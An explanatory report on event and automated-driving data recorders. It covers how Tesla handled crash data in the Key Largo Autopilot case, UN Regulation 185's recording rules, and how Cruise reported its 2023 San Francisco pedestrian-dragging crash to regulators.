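After the crash, the car packed its data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), an opinionated article based on the trial transcripts, lists camera video, EDR data and messages from the car's internal network among the file's contents.

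According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car normally then compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla, whose system indexes it under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer. The system then unpacks the files, spreads them across its servers and indexes them again under an ID for the trip. Tesla can use these files to make an "augmented video" of what the car's software detected, processed and commanded.

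Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, that the crash happened at 9:14 p.m. Electrek cites server logs that show the crash data file in storage from 9:16 p.m. Florida time. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, as Teslas routinely did. Unlinking removes the entry a computer uses to find a file. Ordinary software can no longer open the file, but its contents stay in memory until something overwrites them.

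### What Tesla told the police and the plaintiffs

Corporal David Riso led the Florida Highway Patrol's investigation. In May 2019 he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena for the crash data. Riso testified that the lawyer said he didn't and told him what to write in a letter instead. According to Electrek, Tesla then sent call logs and other data from the car's entertainment system and a copy of the owner's manual, but no Autopilot data.

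In June, Riso brought the wreck's touchscreen computer and Autopilot computer to a meeting that Tesla had arranged at one of its service centres. A technician plugged the touchscreen computer into another Tesla, copied some data to Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. Thadani and Siddiqui report that the technician later swore he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but that Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. Powering on that computer was risky because doing so could start a software update that would overwrite the unlinked file.

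Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla produced footage from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but said it had never received the complete snapshot.

### Tesla's explanation

Tesla says it made an honest mistake. It searched for the computer's ID and the trip ID, found neither, and concluded that the car had not sent the snapshot. It couldn't check the car's copy because it understood that the police had the computers. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had acted improperly. He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the data, which showed that McGee had time to react. Tesla also says it has produced similar data in other lawsuits.

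A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database, which could explain the missing index entries. Yet Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the original file, untouched. Both accounts could be true if someone deleted the unpacked files and their index entries while the original survived elsewhere, but nobody has publicly established who deleted what, or why.

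The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberate concealment and asked the court either to rule for them without a trial or to treat Autopilot as proven defective. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom refused both requests. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had wilfully withheld or tried to destroy data, but she called its conduct a "negligent failure" and made it pay the plaintiffs' costs. Her finding deserves more weight than Electrek's conclusion that Tesla lied, because she had reviewed the depositions and both sides' arguments, but it shows only that the plaintiffs had not met a high bar for proving bad faith.

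Even if Tesla's account is true, it shows a serious weakness. A missing index entry was enough to hide the record from the only company that could search for it, and nobody outside Tesla could tell that its answer was wrong.

### How the plaintiffs recovered the file

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested powering on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' technical expert, a hacker known as greentheonly who had long recovered data from damaged Teslas, objected that this was a way to destroy evidence. After the two sides agreed on terms for access, engineers made a bit-for-bit copy of the computer's flash memory. Such a copy includes space marked as free, where unlinked files remain, and examiners can search the copy without changing the original.

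Greentheonly opened the copy on a laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Alan Moore, the forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, found the file's name, its path on Tesla's server and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The plaintiffs could then ask for that specific file and use the checksum to test whether Tesla's copy matched the car's.

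The recovery took a good deal of luck. The police had kept the hardware, nothing had overwritten the file, and outsiders could still read the memory. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could no longer extract the data after a similar crash.

### What the data added

McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and was looking down, so his part in the crash was clear that evening, but the car's part was not. The table combines the augmented video with facts from the same court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The times marked "about" assume a steady 62 mph, or 91 feet a second.

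| Before impact | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 66 s | – | Visual alert: cruise control will not brake, because the driver is overriding it |
| About 3.8 s | Over 350 ft | Radar detects the stationary Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs |
| About 1.9 s | 170 ft | The video shows the car detecting a vehicle |
| 1.65 s | About 150 ft | Autopilot aborts with a visual alert and gives no cause |
| About 1.3 s | 116 ft | The video shows the car detecting a pedestrian |

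The car also detected the stop sign and the end of the drivable road, but it gave no audible warning of them and never braked. The video shows it planning a path straight through the Tahoe.

Could it have stopped? Under hard braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 62 mph (27.7 m/s) needs

27.7² / (2 × 8) ≈ 48 m,

or about 157 feet. Detection at 170 feet left almost no time to decide. Detection at 350 feet would have left about two seconds, which makes the radar log important. But a radar return is not an identified obstacle, and, as in Ford's cars, makers hesitate to brake on radar alone. Moore himself never concluded that automatic emergency braking should have activated. McGee, by contrast, accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds away.

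Recovering the data did not settle every dispute. McGee was pressing the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road, and the two sides disagreed about whether this had disabled emergency braking. Moore said a flag in the car's map data marked a restricted zone where Autopilot should have disengaged or warned the driver. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) says it had flagged the road for reduced speed. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the snapshot showed McGee's hands off the wheel, while Tesla says the car detected them on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, though these statements may refer to different moments.

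Even the number of warnings is uncertain. Tesla counts one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds before the crash. The court order lists only the cruise-control alert 66 seconds before the crash and the abort message after that. If both counts are right, the other three alerts must have come in the nine seconds before the cruise-control alert. A published definition of each alert and a time-stamped list would have settled this.

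Tesla also had records from before the crash of McGee misusing Autopilot. In three months of owning the car, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Despite these records, Tesla did not significantly restrict his access.

### The trial and the appeal

Both sides used the augmented video at trial in July 2025. Tesla argued that it showed how much time an attentive driver would have had, while the plaintiffs argued that it showed the car failing to warn its driver that the road was ending.

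The plaintiffs also called three witnesses who testified only about Tesla's handling of the data. Bloom ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla objects that what a company does with data after a crash can't show whether the car was defective beforehand. That is a reasonable point about engineering, though jurors may fairly wonder why a company failed to produce evidence it says would have helped it.

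In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025). Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs answered in September, and in November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026).

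### The Texas crash of June 2026

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 went straight through a T-junction in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name. Three days later Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, posted the company's reading of the crash data on X. He wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, reached 73 mph and kept pressing the pedal after the crash (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

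The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report of 15 July, states that data recovered from the car show that the driver had engaged the system, then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The driver's statement that he had turned the system on was therefore true but incomplete. Transport Topics (2026) had paraphrased Elluswamy as saying that the system wasn't engaged, which doesn't distinguish a system that is off from one that the driver has overridden.

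Tesla's account was right, but it still needed confirming because Tesla had an interest in the answer and chose which values to publish. An outsider could not check whether it had left out a relevant alert or steering command. Key Largo also shows that a maker can be wrong about its own records, even if it is sincere. The stakes were high for the driver, whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published its findings, according to Covering Katy. Confirmation also helps the maker, because people have little reason to trust a company that clears itself.

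The NTSB's confirmation has limits because Tesla is a party to the investigation and the preliminary report does not identify who decoded the data. A pedal reading also can't show whether the driver pressed the pedal deliberately or by mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the crash.

### Who may read crash data

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an EDR the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others may retrieve the data only with that person's consent, with authorisation from a court or administrative authority, for an NTSB or NHTSA investigation, for emergency medical response, or for safety research that protects the owner's identity. The Act uses Part 563's definition of an EDR, which excludes audio and video, so it doesn't cover the video in a snapshot. It also doesn't clearly cover the rest of a snapshot or a copy on a carmaker's server.

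| Where the data are | How outsiders get access | What they need to read them |
|---|---|---|
| EDR | Owner's consent, court authorisation or a federal investigation | A tool on public sale |
| Other computers in the car | Consent, a warrant or a court-supervised inspection | Often the maker's tool or decryption key, as with Ford's modules |
| Maker's servers | Voluntary disclosure, a warrant, a subpoena or discovery in a lawsuit | The maker's search and export |

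Courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to search an EDR. A Florida appeals court held in *State v. Worsham* (2017) that they generally do, while a California court held in *People v. Diaz* (2013) that a driver had no reasonable expectation of privacy in speed and braking data. Even when a warrant allows police to search a computer, they may not be able to read its data. Riso had the Autopilot computer but still needed Tesla's help to read it.

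A subpoena in 2019 would have legally required Tesla to search for the data. It might have worked if the index entries still existed then, but it would not have let Riso check Tesla's answer. The NTSB is better placed because it can issue subpoenas and has specialists who can question a manufacturer's interpretation of the data. But it investigates few road crashes, and federal law bars the use of its final reports in suits for damages, though not its investigators' factual reports, so families who sue still need the underlying data.

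Privacy is a good reason to limit how much crash data people can obtain and what they may do with it, but it doesn't justify leaving the maker as the only reader. Crash records can reveal where someone drove, whom they called and what they were doing at the wheel, and the Key Largo video shows a woman moments before her death. Encryption protects such data from thieves as well as from examiners like greentheonly. One suitable limit would be to release only the minutes around a crash, under a court's confidentiality order. Letting others see the data only with the owner's consent isn't enough, because the owner may be the driver at fault. Benavides Leon's family had no property right in the data from the car that killed her.

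## The data elements required by UN Regulation No. 185

In the Key Largo case, Tesla decided what the car recorded, and for years only Tesla could search for the file. UN Regulation No. 185 takes some of those decisions away from manufacturers by requiring vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) to carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) and by regulating access to the data. It does not cover partial automation, so a car with Autopilot or BlueCruise would not need a DSSAD.

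### Which countries the rules bind

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, approved the regulation at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and two classes of small four-wheeled vehicle. Its companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), covers the same subject under a different treaty.

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU countries, Britain and Japan. When an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle under the agreement, the other countries accept the approval. After the forum's vote, a notice dated 30 July 2026 gives the parties six months to object (United Nations, 2026). If no more than one-fifth do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't yet apply the regulation, is not bound by it.

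GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China and imposes much weaker obligations. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its national process for adopting all or part of the text. A party that decides it can't adopt the text only has to explain why in writing. American makers therefore have no duty to fit a DSSAD. In July 2026 NHTSA opened a one-year consultation on its voluntary ADS guidance, which may include a chapter on data capture.

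According to the session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on three things the maker supplies: a safety management system, a safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring once the vehicle is on the road. Authorities then need a way to check whether the safety case was right. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of TRL's work for the British government on what a DSSAD should record, Chen and Hynd (2025) want regulators to use DSSAD data to compare how a vehicle behaved with how its maker claimed it would.

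### Time-stamped events

The DSSAD keeps event records throughout a trip and time-series records around a trigger. The event records have no sampling rate and are not limited to a window of a few seconds. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* lists the events in the first four rows below as required. The others come from Chen and Hynd's list, which predates the adopted text by a year.

| Event | Status | What an investigator learns |
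|---|---|---|
| Activation of an ADS feature | Required | When the software began to drive |
| Deactivation | Required | When it stopped driving |
| Leaving the permitted conditions | Required | Whether the vehicle was somewhere, or in weather, that its maker had not designed it for |
| Fallback response | Required | When the software gave up on the trip and began to bring the vehicle to a safe state |
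| Request for a person to take over | On TRL's 2025 list | Whether anyone had a chance to respond |
| Emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe stop | On TRL's 2025 list | When the software treated the situation as an emergency |
| Detected collision | On TRL's 2025 list | When the vehicle noticed an impact |
| Severe failure of the ADS, a sensor or the vehicle | On TRL's 2025 list | Whether equipment had failed before the event |

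The first two entries matter most for liability. Chen and Hynd point out that if the log shows the ADS was driving, British law would hold the company behind the system responsible rather than the person on board.

That makes the exact moment of deactivation important, and the regulation still defines it loosely. For example, a car on a motorway might chime at 18:04:10 because its exit is coming up, then request a takeover at 18:04:40. The driver grips the wheel at 18:04:46, the car hits a barrier at 18:04:47, and the software disengages at 18:04:49. One manufacturer might date the start of the handover from the chime and another from the request.

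GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed that an advance notice such as the chime should not count as the start of the handover, because the existing text does not clearly define it. They also want the ADS to keep the car under safe control until the handover is complete, gradually reducing its control as the driver takes over. In this example, the ADS and the driver were therefore both steering for three seconds. If the log had only a single entry for deactivation, the crash would appear two seconds before it, and the software alone would seem responsible. Separate entries for the start and end of the handover would at least show that the crash happened in between.

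Remote staff make it even harder to tell who is in control. A British paper from the same session separates four activities: disabling a feature remotely, watching over a fleet, giving the software information while it drives, and driving the vehicle. The remote person becomes the driver only in the last. The paper proposes agreeing on these categories before writing new requirements. Until then, manufacturers could describe the same kind of remote help differently.

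### Data around a trigger

The DSSAD also saves time-series data when triggered by an event such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the rules give a recording period only for the images and give no sampling rates, although in February 2026 the working group agreed on text about recording intervals.

| Data | Status | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | Required around a trigger | How the vehicle moved before and after the event |
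| Sensor information, including detected objects | Required around a trigger; definition of detected objects agreed in February 2026 | What the software had registered |
| Images | Mandatory, from 7 s before the trigger to 7 s after it | What was really there |

The draft sent to the forum in March did not yet make the images mandatory. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction dated 16 April, filled in that field of the table and set the 14-second interval.

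Seven seconds before the trigger is a sensible minimum. In Tempe, the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the images would have begun before the software's first mistake. In Philadelphia, Ford's module kept only two seconds, and investigators could not tell when another car had swerved out of the way, which seven seconds would probably have shown. The seven seconds after the trigger can be too short. If a car stopped after a collision and moved off again ten seconds later, the images would miss the second movement. In September 2026 Britain listed as an open question what the DSSAD should record after a vehicle has reached its safe state.

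What the images will show also depends on their resolution. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), a conference abstract from the week in which the forum voted, describes the necessary resolution as unresolved and gives data volume as one reason for recording little beyond camera images. How much data would that be? If a camera saved ten images a second at 200 kilobytes each, one event would take

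14 × 10 × 0.2 = 28 megabytes.

Six cameras would need 168 megabytes, which is easy to store. It may be harder to write that much to permanent memory in a wrecked car that is losing power, or to send it over a mobile network. But Ford's road images were too coarse to show whether a stopped car had its lights on. If a rule requires images but doesn't require them to be detailed enough to be useful, images across the industry could have the same problem.

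#### Detected objects

The list of detected objects is the most valuable part of the record for explaining a failure, because it is the only element here that contains some of the software's internal state. Together with the images, it lets an investigator tell whether the vehicle missed a pedestrian or detected her and drove on. In *DSSAD* (2026), the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK proposed wording for the element and for the precision of the data, and the group approved a definition the same month.

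A record of detected objects alone would not have explained the Tempe crash. Investigators also needed the predicted paths and planned actions, and the guidance summary includes neither. They would have learned from a DSSAD that the car had detected something ahead and not braked. That would have narrowed the search considerably, but prediction, planning and the one-second suppression of braking would have remained possible causes.

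Future software may not have a list of objects to record. In October 2026 Japan asked for work on "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. Its paper lists the difficulty of finding root causes after accidents as one concern. Such a model may turn camera images into steering commands without producing an entry such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead". A maker could add a module that lists objects for the recorder, but the list might not match what the driving model responded to. The sensor data would then be better evidence, because engineers could feed it to the same version of the model and experiment. The Commission had already raised end-to-end systems in the DSSAD talks in March 2025, and they are now a topic for the second phase of the UN's work, planned for 2026 to 2028.

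### Storage, power failure and access

A DSSAD may store its data on the vehicle or elsewhere, but either way UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for the data to be readily available through an electronic interface that follows a public standard. This is a clear improvement on the Ford modules that only Ford could read, and it fixes an older complaint. *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), from OICA, the international association of vehicle makers, objected that an earlier UN rule had no common requirements for availability, access or retrieval, and that some countries wanted to add data elements of their own, such as location.

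Even with a standard interface, the right to use it still depends largely on national law. Such an interface also would not have prevented Tesla's failure to find the Key Largo file, because it can only deliver data that the maker's system locates.

Under the guidance, entries for activation and deactivation must also be available to the person in the vehicle on its own display, although data protection rules may restrict access to the times. Without the times, the display could be nearly useless in a dispute, because a driver accused of speeding at 18:04 needs to show that the ADS was on at that moment.

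In February 2026 the working group agreed on wording for power and communication failures but left open the question of fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the session notes. The two subjects are related because storing data off the vehicle protects it from fire only if the vehicle has sent it in time. The most detailed of Ford's telematics programs delivered nothing from the last five minutes before the San Antonio crash. Chen and Hynd expect a DSSAD to prevent tampering, protect personal data and keep its records for a defined period. Manufacturers and the British government each submitted proposals for the length of that period.

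### A near miss under the rules

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) along a street lined with parked vans. A cyclist rides out from between two of them, 15 metres ahead. The software takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s², so the taxi needs

11.1 × 0.3 + 11.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 12.1 m

to stop. It halts almost three metres short. The cyclist swerves, falls and breaks a wrist without touching the taxi, which waits until the road is clear and drives on. The next day the cyclist complains that the taxi should have been going more slowly past the vans.

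The DSSAD has an entry for the activation of the ADS at the start of the shift. It may have one for the emergency braking, if the rule for that event covers a vehicle that carries on afterwards. But no collision occurred, so there is no trigger of that kind to save the images or the detected objects. An EDR would not help either. The UN's speed trigger is 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and in that time the taxi's braking changes its speed by only

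7 × 0.15 = 1.05 m/s, or 3.8 km/h.

To set off that trigger, braking would have to reach 14.8 m/s², about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres can achieve.

Small changes to the story change the record:

| What happens | Time-stamped entry | Images and other time-series data |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi stops short | At most one for emergency braking | Not saved |
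| It touches the bicycle and detects the contact | Collision | Saved |
| It touches the bicycle and detects nothing | None for the contact | Not saved |
| It stops short, then a fault makes it abandon the trip | Fallback | Probably saved, since Chen and Hynd give a system-initiated fallback as an example of a trigger |

The third row repeats the ITU's case of Molly. A recorder triggered only by a detected collision depends on the system whose failure it is supposed to document. In the first row, the maker may well have kept the data for its own monitoring, because engineers generally want to see such cases, but the cyclist would then have to rely on the maker to produce it.

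### The dispute over time to collision

The European Commission wanted a trigger that would catch near misses. Such a trigger could use time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. When the cyclist appears, the time to collision is 15 / 11.1 = 1.35 seconds, so a trigger set at 1.5 seconds would save the record.

The working group considered the idea over many months. Britain submitted a paper on near misses in January 2025, and according to the documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, the debate was most intense that autumn. On 31 October OICA and CLEPA, the European association of parts suppliers, filed a position opposing the Commission's plan. On 5 November the Commission proposed a definition of the trigger. SAE International commented on the thresholds later that month, and on 2 December the Commission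 submitted two more papers, one on "Euclidean and predicted" time to collision.

Those two adjectives point to the main technical difficulty. A Euclidean measure presumably uses the straight-line distance between two vehicles. On an ordinary two-lane road, two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h each close at 27.8 m/s. When they are 20 metres apart, the straight-line time to collision is about 0.7 seconds, although they pass safely in their own lanes. The recorder would save an event for nearly every oncoming car. A measure based on predicted paths avoids this, but it relies on predictions by the vehicle's own software. Uber's software did not predict that the woman would be at least partly in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before the car hit her. If she had got clear with a second to spare, the software might never have predicted it.

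The Commission has since presented evidence on how well such measures work. A paper of October 2026 tested them on SHRP2, a collection of recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored each measure by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the measure rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Time to collision scored 0.832 and the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, while guessing would score 0.5.

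A score of 0.83 is useful for comparing fleets, which is the paper's subject, but weak for a trigger. Crashes and near-crashes are so rare that false alarms would outnumber them even at a low rate. If a trigger misfired in 1% of the minutes a taxi spends driving, a ten-hour shift would produce six false events. These could displace a real one unless the recorder has enough memory or a way to rank events. Adding memory is easier than finding a perfect threshold, and a false event only takes up storage, so the trigger is still worth including if it is set carefully.

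The first version of the rules leaves near misses to the second phase. In March 2026 the working group concluded that the concept of a near miss and the safety benefit of recording near misses needed clarifying first.

### Triggers for heavy vehicles

Lorries and buses raise a different problem, because a change in speed says little about how serious a collision was for everyone else. If a 40-tonne lorry travelling at 50 km/h runs into a stationary 1.5-tonne car and pushes it along, the lorry slows by

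50 × 1.5 / 41.5 ≈ 1.8 km/h.

A collision with a lorry can kill the people in a car while changing the lorry's speed by less than a quarter of the amount needed to trigger a car's EDR. Chen and Hynd note the same weakness for cars that hit pedestrians or cyclists, which is one reason they want a DSSAD to cover more kinds of event.

The makers and suppliers submitted a paper on the time-series trigger for heavy vehicles in January 2026. In *DSSAD* (2026), dated the same day, CLEPA and OICA also asked for clarification of the signal that an EDR passes to the DSSAD in heavy vehicles with airbags. Many heavy vehicles have no airbags, so airbag deployment can't serve as a common trigger. A lorry with an ADS already tracks the objects around it, and contact with one of them would be a better trigger than the lorry's own loss of speed.

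### How the earlier rules compare

The DSSAD first became a legal requirement in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. Under that regulation, the DSSAD records only events: activations, deactivations and their causes, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second. The data must remain retrievable after a standard crash test and without the vehicle's main power supply. Such a log can show that the system issued a takeover request at 18:04:40, but not what was on the road.

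| Rule or standard | Applies to | What it adds | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | Time-stamped events | Binding for approval |
| UN Regulation 160 | EDRs in cars and vans | Time-series data around a crash | Binding for approval |
| SAE J3197 | ADS | Minimum set of elements, trigger thresholds, common record format | Voluntary |
| IEEE 1616.1 | ADS, Levels 3 to 5 | Definitions of elements, protection of the diagnostic port | Voluntary |
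| GB 44497 | ADS in China | National recording requirements | Mandatory in China |
| UN Regulation 185 | ADS in cars, buses and lorries | Events, time-series data and images together | Binding for approval once in force |

The two voluntary standards came earlier than the UN's general rule and cover much of the same ground. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) explains that without a human driver, the ADS may be the only source of evidence about a collision. The standard from IEEE (2023), an engineers' association, also describes how different users would use the data. Under the UN rule, an authority can refuse to approve a vehicle without a recorder.

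China's GB 44497 took effect in January 2026, a year before Regulation 185 can take effect. According to UNECE, China's representative told a UN session that month that the country's national regulation on ADS was based on the draft of GTR 26 and added more detailed provisions. A maker that sells in both markets may therefore have to meet two lists of elements. If the definitions differ, investigators will again have logs that use the same word for different things.

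### Partial automation, and whether Europe is ahead

The UN calls a partial automation system a driver control assistance system, or DCAS. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) has applied to these systems since September 2024. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, submitted a paper on data storage for them in September 2025, and another proposal followed in December. For now, a European investigator of a crash like those in the Ford cases has to rely mainly on the EDR and whatever data the manufacturer chose to keep.

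The NTSB has cited Europe's EDR rule as a reason for NHTSA to act, arguing that the European Union already requires comparable data. This is partly right. The EU has required an EDR in every new car since July 2024, while installing one is voluntary in the United States. UN Regulation 160, the rule behind the European requirement, also lists the status of functions such as adaptive cruise control and automatically commanded steering, which Part 563 does not.

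Under the text published by EUR-Lex, however, a car need not record a data element if it has no system or sensor designed to supply it in the prescribed range, resolution and sampling rate, and the maker does not have to fit one. This exemption is sensible for a function the car lacks, but the wording could also excuse a car that has the function and reports its status in another format. The rule also excludes the vehicle's identification number and location.

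The European list also lacks a single element that means "partial automation on". In May 2026 Britain proposed adding a "DCAS status", because some steering functions may be approved only as part of such a system while others exist separately. Elements for distraction and drowsiness warnings are also still under negotiation. The NTSB's comparison therefore holds for the status of individual functions, but not for the driver alerts and driver monitoring that it wants American cars to record. If the San Antonio crash had happened in Germany, the EDR might have recorded that cruise control and steering assistance were on, but it would not have recorded the warnings 29 and 8 seconds before impact.

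The British transport department seems to have had that crash in mind when, at the same May session, it presented a sequence of driver alerts from an NTSB investigation. The stages at five and eight seconds match Ford's. Sampling rates are also contested. In March the group chose ten samples a second for EDRs rather than two, despite manufacturers' complaints about the burden, but June notes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs show that the rates for some elements were still in dispute.

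The group has also put off deciding what an EDR must record in a vehicle that already has a DSSAD. The working group on ADS is taking over work on the DSSAD from it, and a November 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would create a new group for EDRs alone. A car that drives itself on the motorway and offers partial automation elsewhere will need both recorders, and an investigator will want them to define "activated" in the same way.

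## What Cruise recorded and what it reported in San Francisco

UN Regulation 185 will require driverless vehicles to keep images and records of detected objects from around the time of a collision. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, already kept both for its cars in San Francisco, along with their software's predictions and plans. On 2 October 2023 one of these cars hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Engineers learned from the car's data why it had done this, but Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first two written reports to NHTSA.

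Most of the public evidence comes from Cruise itself. Cruise (2024) filed a report with a Californian regulator on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent attached. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash from these two documents and notes that much of the law firm's report concerns who knew what and who told whom. Cruise removed confidential business information from Exponent's analysis, including some of the rules the software used to rate a collision's severity, so outsiders can't check those rules.

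### Why the car started moving again

At about 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car was crossing Market Street beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and its driver later fled. Exponent reconstructed the following sequence, counting from the moment the Cruise car touched her:

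| Seconds | Speed of Cruise car (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | – | Software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | First stop |
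| 1.83 | – | Car moves off to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | – | Traction control responds to her body resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | – | A mismatch in wheel rotation makes the software order an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop, about 20 feet further on |

The software detected the collision but got its location wrong. It inferred which side of the car had been hit from the positions of objects it had tracked just before contact. By then the lidar was picking up only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, and the tracked position put her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore registered a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but its response to a side collision was to pull over in the outermost lane.

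The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the first error.

After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person. Exponent therefore ruled out the software's unsteady classification of the woman, a problem also seen in the Tempe crash, as a cause of the dragging. The left-hand camera showed the woman's lower legs until the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others.

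Could it have avoided hitting her at all? Exponent calculates that the software had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed in the lane. Software that waited for her to appear there had no time left. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so software that responded to that first collision had

2.9 − 0.78 ≈ 2.1 s

in which to start braking. Exponent says that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to square with its own figure. It does list the failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but when planning its own path it did not consider what such a collision might do. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too, but an attentive one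 would not have driven on without checking.

The timings can also be used to test recording rules. The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, so a recorder taking ten samples a second could miss it and show one continuous movement. Regulation 185 requires images until seven seconds after the trigger. If contact had been the trigger, the images would have ended 1.8 seconds before the car's final stop.

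### What Cruise knew by the next morning

Evidence of the dragging existed that night but took hours to reach managers. A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and he took more than 100 photos and videos. Cruise told him to bring his phone in instead of posting the pictures to the usual chat channel, and the pictures were in its incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database that day, but it does not record who looked at which files. Cruise did not interview its remote operators in Arizona about the crash until more than a week later. According to the interviewer's notes, one said that "you could see and hear the bumps".

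The car had sent a 14-second video within minutes, but the clip ended before the car moved off again. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m. Nobody at Cruise knew it was available, because the system notified staff only once it had processed all of the car's data, at 6:28 a.m. The director of systems integrity had already worked out from the remote centre's data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this at 3:45 a.m. in a channel with 77 colleagues, and managers discussed it at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45.

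Soon after midnight, before they knew about the dragging, Cruise's press staff had drafted a statement saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They kept giving this statement to reporters into the afternoon, after senior members of the team had learned that it was false. Quinn Emanuel attributes this to a fixation on correcting early news stories, which had blamed Cruise for the first collision and left out the Nissan.

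### What officials saw

Cruise briefed several public bodies on 3 October. Its staff planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

| Public body | What Cruise showed | When it learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The full video, with connection failures; on one showing, the presenter paused it after the impact and never resumed | After the meeting, from the file Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m. |
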